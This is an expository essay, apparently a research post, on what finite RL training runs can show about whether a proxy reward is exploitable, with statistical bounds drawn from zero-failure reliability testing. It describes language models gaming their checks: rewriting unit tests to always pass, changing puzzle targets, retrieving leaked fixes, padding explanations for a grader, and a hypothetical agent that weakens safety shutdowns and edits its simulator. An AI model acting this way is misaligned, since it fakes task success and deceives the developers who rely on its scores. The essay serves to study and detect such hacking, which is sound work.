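# What a finite optimization run can show about whether a proxy reward is exploitable

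## Proxy rewards, exploits and the record a training run leaves

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after the initial training on text, mainly to improve them at programming, mathematics and following instructions. The score is usually a proxy for what the developers want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests as a proxy for working code.

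The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes, and the true reward is the designer's objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) writes them as r̃(x, y) and r*(x, y) for an input x and an output y, and calls the difference r* − r̃ the proxy gap. It describes reward hacking as optimization moving probability towards outputs that score well on r̃ and badly on r*. All the usual sources of reward leave some gap. A reward model trained on human preferences reduces many people's judgements to one number, and an AI judge misses some flaws. An automatic checker seems more objective, but it checks only the final answer, not how the model reached it.

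If a training run ends and nobody has seen any reward hacking, the developers have learned something about the model, the proxy and the training procedure. How much they have learned about each depends on how training works and what the run records.

### A test that passes without a solution

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment that makes the gap between the proxy reward and the intended task easy to see. The model must combine given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. With 3, 5, 7 and a target of 26, the expression 3 × 7 + 5 works. The model receives two files, and it can edit both. One holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and the other holds a test that checks the answer. The model can fill in the blank honestly, or it can cheat by changing the target to 15 and submitting 3 + 5 + 7, or by rewriting the test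 so that it always returns "true".

The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle, and the researchers log it but don't use it in training. An attempt with proxy reward 1 and true reward 0 counts as reward hacking. An exploit is a behaviour that earns high proxy reward while failing the intended task. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to shift the target in about 60% of its attempts, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned to disable the test in up to 96%.

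Larger coding environments offer more ways to exploit the reward. The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists retrieving the original fix from leaked project history, modifying the tests, and overfitting to the tests that the model can see. A retrieved fix may be good code, and the objection is to how the model got it. Researchers therefore have to define what counts as a hack, and because their definitions differ, a report of zero hacks holds only under the definition used. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems with two loopholes. One loophole let a model write its own test function, and they counted even a correct solution as a hack if a rigged test function came with it. The other rewarded passing the examples shown in the prompt, and they counted an attempt as a hack only if it passed every example and failed every other test.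 Code that memorizes the examples and happens to pass one other test is not a hack under that second definition.

### One training step

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, or a close relative of it. A step begins with a batch of tasks. For each task the current model, which the literature calls the policy, produces a group of attempts, called rollouts. They differ from one another because the model samples its words at random. The proxy reward scores each rollout, and the algorithm compares each score r with the rest of its group:

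advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

The algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make the words in rollouts with positive advantage more likely and those in rollouts with negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each update and usually adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The next step samples from the updated model.

If 4 of 16 rollouts on one task pass the tests and score 1 while the other 12 score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing rollout then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. (Some versions, such as the one in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), don't divide by the standard deviation, which would give +0.75 and −0.25.) If one of the 4 passing rollouts rewrote the tests, it gets the same advantage as the three honest solutions, so the update makes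 test-rewriting more likely along with honest problem-solving.

If all 16 rollouts in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. *RePO* (2025) notes that this is common when tasks are very easy or very hard for the model. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain access-control decisions, but in one run they rewarded it only for stating the right decision. The model could already do that, and 137 of the 150 steps carried no learning signal. A run's length in steps can therefore overstate how much optimization took place.

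### Other ways to apply pressure, and how to measure it

Best-of-n sampling optimizes against a proxy reward without training the model. The model produces n answers, and the procedure keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, even if that answer is an exploit. Raising n increases the optimization pressure on the proxy.

A common measure of pressure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For an output y it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of y under the new policy and its probability under the old, and averages this over the outputs that the new policy produces. The unit is the nat. Zero means no change, and one nat means that the new policy's typical outputs have become roughly 2.7 times as likely as they were. For best-of-n nobody has to estimate it from samples, because a formula gives it:

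KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 16 samples produces a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats from the original policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested best-of-n up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. To compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, they used a large reward model, which they called the gold reward, as a stand-in for the true reward and trained smaller proxies on its judgements.

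Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both in improving the gold reward and in damaging it. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare optimization pressure across methods. A policy can drift far in ways unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers measured pressure by the proxy score. Steps and number of samples are easy to count but are cruder measures. Even step counts are hard to compare between runs, because the weight on the drift penalty varies. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04, while Deng and colleagues mostly used 0.001. A claim that one run involved more optimization than another is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the measure.

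### What the run records, and when hacking starts

The log of an ordinary training run contains proxy scores, perhaps the KL divergence, and the rollouts if someone stored them, but not the true reward. Arunkumar and colleagues could measure the true reward because they chose a task in which a program can compute exactly which features decided each case. When they trained a model against one flawed proxy, it finished with a proxy reward of 0.940, but its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The run would have looked successful from the proxy scores alone. The model had learned to pad its explanations, and in one late example it cited eight features when three had decided the case.

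Developers without such a column rely on rules, human readers, or other models to detect reward hacking in the rollouts, and these methods miss some cases. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company did not notice Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack until late in training. Its later systems review every environment automatically, yet human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and some flawed environments got past review. A run in which nobody detected reward hacking may therefore still contain some.

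Let H_t be the share of rollouts at step t that hack. When hacking does appear, the useful summary is its onset, the first step at which H_t reaches a stated threshold. Deng and colleagues use one half. The choice of threshold matters because a run can contain plenty of hacking and still have no onset if H_t stays below one half.

A run that stops before its onset is censored, a term from the statistics of survival times. If a medical trial ends after five years with a patient still alive, it has established only a lower limit on that patient's lifespan. Similarly, a clean run of T steps shows that the onset lies beyond T, provided that the detector works, but not when it will occur. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (Prime Intellect, 2026) contains two examples. In one experiment, researchers secretly rewarded a small model for using an arbitrary word in its stories. When the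 word was "Tuesday", it appeared in 47.7% of the stories at step 100, when the run stopped, and the share was still climbing. The table correctly gives the time to 50% as "> 100". In a separate experiment, a larger model had not taken up its hidden word within 100 steps. Both onsets are censored at 100, although the "Tuesday" run was a step or two from the threshold.

Treating T as the onset can make a predictor look more accurate than it is. Deng and colleagues do this for convenience when they evaluate SimHack, their simulator for predicting onset. For one of their eight test recipes, the one with a lower learning rate, they report a prediction error of exactly zero, both for the simulator and when real runs predict other real runs. The most likely explanation is that most of the runs, real and simulated, ended without crossing the threshold and so were assigned the same number. Leaving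 that recipe out raises the simulator's average error from 11.3% to about 12.9%. The correction is small here but would be large in a collection of mostly clean runs.

### Four questions about one clean run

The running example is an invented training run, about the size that Deng and colleagues used. A language model trains on coding tasks for 400 steps, with a test suite as the proxy reward. Each step samples 16 rollouts for each of 16 tasks, which makes 256 rollouts per step and 102,400 in all. A detector checks every rollout and flags none. People may want to use this record to answer at least four questions.

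*Does this trained model hack?* This is the easiest question to settle directly, because the developers can sample the finished model as often as they like. None of the 102,400 rollouts from training came from the finished model. The last 256 came from the model just before its final update, and the earliest came from a model close to the starting one. Neighbouring steps usually differ little, so the late rollouts are fair evidence about the finished model on similar tasks. The early ones are much weaker evidence, since hacking can spread fast. In Prime Intellect's experiments, a planted hack typically went from near zero to about half of all rollouts in roughly 20 steps.

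*Would the same recipe hack if run again?* A recipe is the starting model, the training tasks and their order, and the settings. Two runs of the same recipe still differ in their seed, the random number that governs sampling, so an exploit that turns up by luck in one run may not turn up in the other. Deng and colleagues ran each of their test recipes ten times. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five, the error averaged 23.5% across recipes. The invented record provides only one observation for this question, because its 102,400 rollouts all come from the same sequence of updates. A count of zero in one run puts a far looser upper limit on the rate than a count of zero in 102,400 independent draws.

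*Would a longer or stronger run hack?* The record doesn't show this, because it is censored at the run's last step. If a run ended at step 400, hacking might or might not start to climb at step 401. "Stronger" can mean more rollouts per task, a higher learning rate or a more capable starting model. The recipe clearly matters, since Deng and colleagues found that sampling more rollouts per task could make hacking start earlier, as could putting the easy tasks first.

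A clean run is weakest as evidence about whether the proxy is exploitable at all, because clean or nearly clean runs also occur on proxies with known holes. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers assembled about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, then had trouble getting models to hack them. Qwen models learned to do so only very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on a puzzle environment where the models could edit the test file, and six never learned to exploit it. The researchers then fine-tuned models that had not hacked on about 15,600 worked examples, of which roughly 1.2% happened to contain cheating. After that, most of the models learned to exploit the same tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The proxy was the same in both experiments and only the starting model differed,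 so "exploitable" has to mean exploitable by a given optimizer with a given budget.

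## Why exploitability depends on the optimizer

For almost every proxy reward, developers cannot show by inspecting it before training that no optimizer would ever exploit it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) derives what such a guarantee would require.

Let J(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns. The proxy and the true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

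J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A proxy reward is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Otherwise, it is unhackable on that set. For example, suppose a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is one point per clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more proxy reward but less true reward than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided that each policy is a fixed list of rooms to clean.

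### Three safe policies and a fourth

Whether a proxy is exploitable depends as much on the set of policies as on the proxy itself. Suppose a coding model could end up with any of the policies below. The proxy reward is the share of tasks on which the tests pass, and the numbers are invented.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: solves the easy tasks | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B: also solves some harder ones | 0.60 | 0.55 |
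| C: solves most tasks | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| D: rewrites the tests | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Both rewards rank C above B and B above A, so the proxy is unhackable on those three. Adding D makes it hackable, since D has the highest proxy reward and the lowest true reward. D might become reachable without any change to the test suite, either because someone gave the model write access to the test file or because a more capable model can produce an edit that runs.

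A language model also randomizes, so its policy can be a mixture of A, B and C. A policy that behaves like C on 70% of attempts and like A on the other 30% has a proxy reward of 0.61 and a true reward of 0.54. Its proxy reward is 0.01 higher than B's but its true reward is 0.01 lower, so the proxy is hackable even without D.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, on the set of all stochastic policies (those that assign probabilities to actions), two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so each non-constant reward has a direction in which it rises fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. The result also holds for the set of nearly optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic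 ones, because both still allow small changes in every direction.

For any true reward and almost any finite set of policies, by contrast, some proxy is unhackable without being constant or ranking the policies exactly as the true reward does. The original theorem needed one more condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplies, that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. But such a guarantee covers only the policies in the set. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a repaired proxy unhackable on a set of two, the reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the repaired proxy. Moving from one of these to the other therefore cannot raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, but the proof does not cover the policies in between.

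### Where the path turns

Even if a bad trade exists, an optimizer may never make it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) examines when it would by following the path that optimization takes. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are the frequencies with which it takes each action in each state, counting later steps less. The achievable points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and every corner is a deterministic policy. Optimization moves in the direction of the proxy reward until it reaches a face, then moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy.

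If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, the first stretch always raises both. After a turn that guarantee is gone. A two-dimensional example shows why. Let x be real problem-solving and y be padding that impresses the grader, each between 0 and 1, with

proxy reward = x + 0.5y, true reward = x − 0.5y

The gradients of the two rewards are about 53 degrees apart. Starting from x = 0.2 and y = 0.2, steepest ascent on the proxy increases problem-solving (x) twice as fast as padding (y), and it reaches the wall at x = 1 when y = 0.6. By then the proxy reward has risen from 0.3 to 1.3 and the true reward from 0.1 to 0.7. Problem-solving is now at its maximum, so only padding can raise the proxy further. When y reaches 1, the proxy reward is 1.5 and the true reward has fallen to 0.5. If the run had stopped at the wall, the true reward would have risen at every step.

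Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimizing a proxy reward makes the true reward rise and then fall. They used small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and random transition tables, with up to 512 states, and saw this pattern in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. That fraction depends on how they sampled the pairs of true and proxy rewards, so I wouldn't apply it to language models.

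Under the same account, the rule for early stopping is to end training once the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector, where θ is an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards. In the example, the gain per unit of distance is 1.12 before the wall and 0.5 after it. With θ at 53 degrees, the threshold is 0.89, so the rule stops training at the wall. A designer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 20 degrees would use a threshold of 0.38 and keep training while the true reward declined.

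With a correct θ, the rule prevented every drop in the experiments. It also stopped many harmless runs too soon, losing 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The larger problem is that θ depends on the true reward, which an ordinary training log doesn't contain.

### A perfect optimizer and a fixed proxy

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models optimization at its limit. A designer writes a proxy reward once, before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how likely each policy is to produce each outcome, and it picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy reward and the true reward both depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

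They define catastrophe by comparing the expected true rewards of two agents. The first acts without any information, like a robot with an untrained neural network, and mostly falls over and does little harm. Its expected true reward is the "contemporary value". The second expertly optimizes an arbitrary reward and may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Its expected true reward, the "primordial value", is much lower. A catastrophe is performance below a chosen threshold V between these two values.

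The main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must carry to keep such an agent above the threshold:

bits required ≥ (1/p) × KL(V ‖ q)

Here q is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The KL term compares two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V and q. The quantity p is the highest attainability of any outcome, where attainability is the chance that an agent with full knowledge of the environment could bring about that exact outcome.

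With V = 0.5 and q = 0.001, the KL term is about 4 bits. If p is one in a thousand, the proxy needs at least 4,000 bits of information about what the designer wants, the size of a short paragraph. If p is one in a billion, it needs at least 4 billion bits, or about 500 megabytes. The conclusion that a safe proxy is impractical therefore depends heavily on p being tiny. Marklund and colleagues think p is tiny because they treat an outcome as a complete record of the future, and no agent can reliably produce one particular record.

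The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about another, even a nearly identical one. Real reward models depend on generalizing between similar cases. A second theorem allows for generalization by grouping outcomes into cells with the same true reward, and p becomes the chance of reaching the most attainable cell. How much this helps depends on whether the outcomes in a cell are attainable in the same environments. Suppose a cell contains 1,000 outcomes and each is attainable in one environment out of a thousand. If they are all attainable in the same environments, the agent can reach the cell one time in a thousand and the bound stays the same. If their attainability is independent, it can reach the cell 63% of the time, and the factor 1/p drops from 1,000 to 1.6. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue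 for something close to the first case, since similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. This seems to be the weakest part of the argument, because people usually care about broad results that an agent can reach in many ways.

The assumption of a perfect optimizer matters just as much. In the paper's example, a coding agent manages an energy grid's software under a proxy that rewards few outages and passing simulation tests. A very capable agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. A weak agent would struggle to get a single code change accepted.

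They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which applies when a penalty for moving away from the uninformed policies limits the optimization pressure. If the uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value, then however little information the designer can convey, there is some proxy and some positive amount of pressure that together beat the contemporary value. The proof doesn't give a way to find that amount. In this model, a proxy that leads to catastrophe under a perfect optimizer can still produce a good result under a limited one, so the designer can't infer from a good result in a limited run whether the proxy would be catastrophic under a perfect optimizer.

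### Normal and heavy-tailed errors

Whether more optimization helps also depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. Write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is now the true reward of an answer and X is the error, both with average zero. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of X, and c their covariance. If V and X are jointly normal, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that for a high score threshold u

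E[V | U > u] ≈ (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × u

With independent errors, c is zero and the fraction is a/(a + b). Let a = 0.64 and b = 0.36. The best of 16 answers has an average proxy reward of 1.77, of which 1.13 is true reward and 0.64 is error. The best of 1,000 has an average proxy reward of 3.24, of which 2.07 is true reward and 1.17 is error. More selection therefore makes the proxy overstate the winner's true reward by a larger amount, but the true reward also keeps rising.

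Normality alone doesn't guarantee this. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so selecting for higher scores lowers the true reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude such cases by assuming that the true reward varies more than the error.

Errors can instead be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. An extreme score then most likely comes from one huge error and is weak evidence of the answer's quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if such errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true reward of selected answers approaches the average for unselected answers as the scores selected for increase.

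A crude version of this needs only one rare exploit. Keep the normal example above, but let one answer in 10,000 contain an exploit that scores 10 and has a true reward of 0. The average true reward of the selected answer becomes:

| Answers sampled | Normal errors only | With the rare exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 100,000 | 2.8 | 0.0 |

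At 16 samples the two proxies are practically indistinguishable. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a defect in the top fraction δ of scores has little effect on best-of-n until n is around 1/δ. A finite pool of answers therefore cannot show that selection stays safe beyond the size of the pool. In one of the paper's simulations, the errors were only slightly heavier-tailed than normal (a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom). The true reward was still rising at n = 512, the largest budget tested, although in theory it must eventually fall back to the average.

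For heavy-tailed proxy rewards, Kwa and colleagues show that some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy. These policies give a tiny extra probability to answers with enormous scores. Best-of-n can't do this with so little KL divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of reward distributions, the proxy gain from best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n. A KL limit that stops best-of-n from exploiting a proxy may therefore fail to stop reinforcement learning from exploiting it.

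The evidence on real reward models is mixed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso found that the scores of two open models were mostly consistent with light tails. But light tails offer less protection when the size of the error depends on the true reward. Gui and colleagues show that if errors are largest for bad answers, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n worse than picking at random. They also checked 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, all on a coding task, the top eighth of answers by score was worse than average. One of the six involved a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, the same family and size as one of the two models whose scores appeared light-tailed.

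### Possible policies and reachable ones

Those figures also support a more relaxed view, since 59 of the 65 combinations showed no such defect. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe most known examples of reward hacking as benign. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Their definition counts the loss of a hundredth in the mixture of A and C as much as the collapse under D. It also includes policies that no training run would find, and they give the example that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

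A mismatch somewhere among all possible policies is weak grounds for alarm, because an optimizer can reach only a small set of them. That set depends on the model, the algorithm and the budget. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that reducing a rich objective to a simple score doesn't prove that hacking must occur. It adds that an error which is rare in the starting model can become common after optimization. The starting model also affects which errors matter. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a middling score for a bad answer can stall training if the starting model produces that answer more readily than the best one. In the Countdown-Code experiments, a little cheating in the fine-tuning data was enough to make an exploit reachable.

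Some possible policy could exploit almost any test suite, so a training run isn't needed to establish that. A testable question specifies the optimizer, the budget, and the drop in real performance that would count as exploitation. For the invented 400-step run, the question could be whether GRPO, with this starting model and these tasks, produces a policy within 102,400 rollouts that raises the test pass rate while lowering the share of tasks actually solved by more than five percentage points.

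## What zero observed hacks bounds

Observing zero hacks is evidence against any hacking rate so high that a hack would almost certainly have turned up, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. The more trials there are, the lower the rates this can exclude. Engineers use the same reasoning to certify parts that have never failed a test, in what they call a zero-failure demonstration test.

### From a clean count to an upper bound

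Suppose each of n independent trials fails with probability p. One trial passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the "rule of three". It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no hacks. It isn't the probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on prior beliefs about the rate.

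Solving for n gives the number of trials needed. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2021) lists the numbers, including those for plans that tolerate a failure or two:

| Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | No failure allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Allowing one failure when testing for a failure rate of at most 10% requires 17 extra trials, but good products then fail the test less often. Falk and Meeker (2023), in *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing*, consider parts that must survive years of flexing, for which the usual requirement is 29 units without a fracture. A part with a true failure rate of 1%, ten times better than required, passes that test only 74.7% of the time, but passes a test of 46 units with one fracture allowed 92.2%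 of the time. A part that only just meets the requirement passes either test about 5% of the time, so the larger test doesn't make bad parts more likely to pass.

The number of failures allowed has to be fixed before testing starts. Suppose a team tests 29 units, sees one failure, and then adds 17 more units to meet the one-failure standard. A part with a failure rate of exactly 10% now has two chances to pass, and passes 7.2% of the time instead of 5%.

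### Rollouts as trials

The invented run had 102,400 rollouts and no flagged hack, which gives an upper bound of 0.0029%, or about 3 hacks per 100,000 rollouts. But the derivation assumed that every trial has the same failure rate and that the trials are independent. Training violates both assumptions because the policy changes at every step, some tasks are easier to hack than others, and each update depends on the rollouts before it.

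When no trial fails, the usual bound holds for the average failure rate even if the rates differ between trials, provided the trials are independent. If their rates are p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of no failure is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). For a given average rate, that product is largest when the rates are all equal, so unequal rates make zero failures less likely. Mattner and Tasto (2014) prove this in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* as part of a more general result. They also show that the standard bounds don't hold in every case, although several earlier papers had claimed that they do. If exactly one trial fails, the standard lower bound on the average rate is slightly too high, but a nominal 95% bound still holds at least 94.8% of the time.

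A version of the bound also holds when outcomes depend on earlier ones. In *Another Note on the Borel-Cantelli Lemma and the Strong Law*, Freedman (1973) studied sequences in which the probability of each event can depend on everything that happened before it. The number of events rarely falls far below the sum of these probabilities. The chance that a run has no hacks while its probabilities add up to 3 or more is at most e^−3, or about 5%. Dividing 3 by 102,400 gives the same bound as before, but now on the average of the policy's actual hack rates during this run.

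The record therefore limits the total to about three expected hacks over the whole run, wherever in the run they fall. The hacking rate could have been zero for 399 steps and 1.2% at the last, since 1.2% of 256 rollouts is about 3. Unless one assumes that the rate changes slowly, the full record gives no tighter bound on the final policy's hacking rate than the last 256 rollouts do. Sampling about 3,000 rollouts from the finished model and finding no hacks would lower that bound to 0.1%, using a small fraction of the compute of another training run.

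An average over tasks can hide a problem in the same way. Deng and colleagues drew on a pool of 992 programming problems. If the invented run cycled evenly through 1,000 tasks, each would get about 102 rollouts, and the bound on the hack rate for any one task would be about 3%. A flaw in a single test suite could easily go unexploited in so few rollouts. All these bounds assume that the detector flags every hack, and they rise if it misses some.

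### Runs as trials

To estimate whether the same recipe would hack if run again, each whole training run counts as one trial, which fails if any hack appears. One clean run (n = 1) gives an upper bound of 95% on the probability that a run hacks, which excludes only recipes that hack on more than 19 out of 20 seeds. Ten clean runs with different seeds lower the bound to 26%, and twenty lower it to 14%.

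The large number of rollouts in each run doesn't tighten the bound. Suppose one seed in five discovers an exploit at step 200 and hacks in half of its rollouts from then on, while the other four never do. Averaged over many seeds, 5% of all rollouts are hacks. If rollouts were independent draws at that rate, the chance of finding no hacks among 102,400 would be less than 1 in 10^2,000. The actual chance is 80%, because it depends almost entirely on whether the run's seed discovers the exploit.

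Rollouts from one run share a changing policy, so their outcomes are correlated. This is consistent with Freedman's result, which concerns the rates along the path that one run took. Another seed takes a different path, so examining twice as many rollouts from the first run gives more information about that run but doesn't show how often other seeds find the exploit. Even ten seeds can miss it, since a recipe that hacks on one seed in five would produce ten clean runs 11% of the time.

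How much seeds differ also depends on the recipe. The 23.5% error that Deng and colleagues found when predicting some runs of a recipe from others was an average across recipes. The error was 8.8% for a recipe that started with the easiest tasks and 44.5% for one that ended with the tasks on which the starting model hacked most. The environments had deliberate loopholes, so these results are weak evidence of how often hacking occurs on an ordinary proxy. But they show that agreement among a few seeds of one recipe is a poor guide to how closely another recipe's seeds will agree.

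Independent runs take a lot of compute. In those experiments, a run with the 4-billion-parameter model took about 49 GPU-hours on average. At that rate, ten seeds would take 490 GPU-hours, the 59 needed for a 5% bound about 2,900, and the 299 needed for a 1% bound about 14,700. The researchers' 325 runs, most of them with a much smaller model, took about 9,000 GPU-hours in total. A developer who has enough compute for only one full run is left with the 95% bound, unless a further assumption or other evidence tightens it.

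### Runs longer than the test

Ten clean seeds of 400 steps bound the chance of hacking within 400 steps. For a planned run of 800 steps, one needs an assumption about how the hazard changes, where the hazard is the chance that hacking begins at the next step, given that it hasn't begun yet. Engineers often use the Weibull distribution, a standard model of lifetimes. It puts the chance that a run is still clean at step t at

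R(t) = exp(−(t/η)^b)

The scale η stretches or compresses time, and the shape b determines whether the hazard falls over time (b < 1), stays constant (b = 1) or rises (b > 1). Machine parts show all three patterns, because manufacturing defects tend to cause early failures, accidents happen at any age, and wear makes old parts more likely to fail. In training, the hazard might fall if exploits appear either early in a run or never, and might rise if the model becomes capable of more exploits as it learns.

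The bound for a longer run follows in three steps. If n runs are clean for t_test steps, the zero-failure test gives

R(t_test) ≥ 0.05^(1/n)

Under the Weibull model, going from t_test to t_goal multiplies the exponent (t/η)^b by (t_goal/t_test)^b, so

R(t_goal) = R(t_test)^((t_goal/t_test)^b)

Putting the first line into the second gives

R(t_goal) ≥ 0.05^((t_goal/t_test)^b / n)

The unknown scale η has dropped out, but b has not. For ten clean seeds of 400 steps, the upper bounds on the chance of hacking are:

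| Length of the future run | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | 19% | 14% | 4% |
| 400 steps | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 800 steps | 35% | 45% | 91% |
| 1,600 steps | 45% | 70% | almost 100% |

The three columns match only at 400 steps, the length tested. At 800 steps, the same ten clean runs give a bound of 35% or 91%, depending on b. Larger values of b move the 800-step bound closer to 100%, and it is 100% if we assume nothing about the hazard after step 400.

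Engineers usually apply the formula in the other direction, testing a few parts for longer than the required life. *Building on Reliability* (Luko and Neubauer, 2021) gives the example of a part that must survive 1,000 cycles with 90% reliability, at 90% confidence. This requires 22 parts that all survive 1,000 cycles or, if b = 2, only 6 that all survive 2,000. Fewer parts are needed because the hazard rises, so a part that survives 2,000 cycles has passed through a more dangerous period than the first 1,000. ASTM accordingly describes a constant hazard as the conservative assumption compared with wear-out. For a training run longer than the tested ones, a constant hazard is instead the more optimistic assumption.

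The same formula works for tests of unequal length if the exponent becomes t_goal^b divided by the sum of the t_test^b values. With b = 1, only the total number of steps matters, so one clean run of 4,000 steps gives the same 26% bound at 400 steps as ten clean runs of 400. The single long run gives a bound of 0.3% with b = 3 and 61% with b = 0.5. Without the Weibull assumption, the bound is 95% because the long run counts as only one run.

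One cannot choose between these values of b from a clean record, because for any b, a large enough scale η makes the probability of a clean record as close to 1 as one likes. ASTM states that b must be assumed when planning a Weibull test, and engineers take it from past failures of similar parts. It is commonly between 1.5 and 2 for flaking in bearings and between 4.5 and 6 for some kinds of metal fatigue in aircraft parts.

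Reward hacking has no comparable record. Someone could estimate b for two known loopholes from Deng and colleagues' 325 runs, but that value might not hold for a proxy whose exploits nobody has found.

Extending a run from 400 steps to 800 can also change its first 400 steps. Deng and colleagues lower the learning rate along a cosine curve during training. If a developer stretches such a curve from 400 steps to 800, the learning rate at step 400 is about half its peak instead of nearly zero. The longer run then differs from the shorter ones well before step 400, so even the bound for its first half no longer strictly applies.

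### Choices made after seeing the results

The zero-failure test assumes that the team decided what counts as a failure before looking at the results. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) studies a case in which the testers deliberately decide this afterwards. They test software that estimates customers' ages at self-checkout tills to stop minors from buying restricted goods. They run it on a set of minors, then set the cutoff just above the highest age it estimated for any of them, so the software is certain to pass. The researchers warn that this could make it look more reliable than a test with a fixed cutoff would.

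Despite that warning, the usual bound holds for independent test subjects, because the probability that more than a share p of all minors would score above the highest of n test scores is again (1 − p)^n. But the method depends on knowing which test subjects are minors, and developers who examine rollouts usually don't know which ones are hacks. If a detector gives each rollout a suspicion score and they raise its threshold until nothing is flagged, they have bounded only the share of rollouts that score above the new threshold, and the hacks may all score below it.

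Shortening the test afterwards causes a similar problem. Suppose one of ten seeds starts hacking at step 390. It is accurate to report ten clean runs of 389 steps, and the 26% bound holds for that length. At 400 steps, however, one run in ten has failed, so the upper bound relevant to someone planning a 400-step run is 39%.

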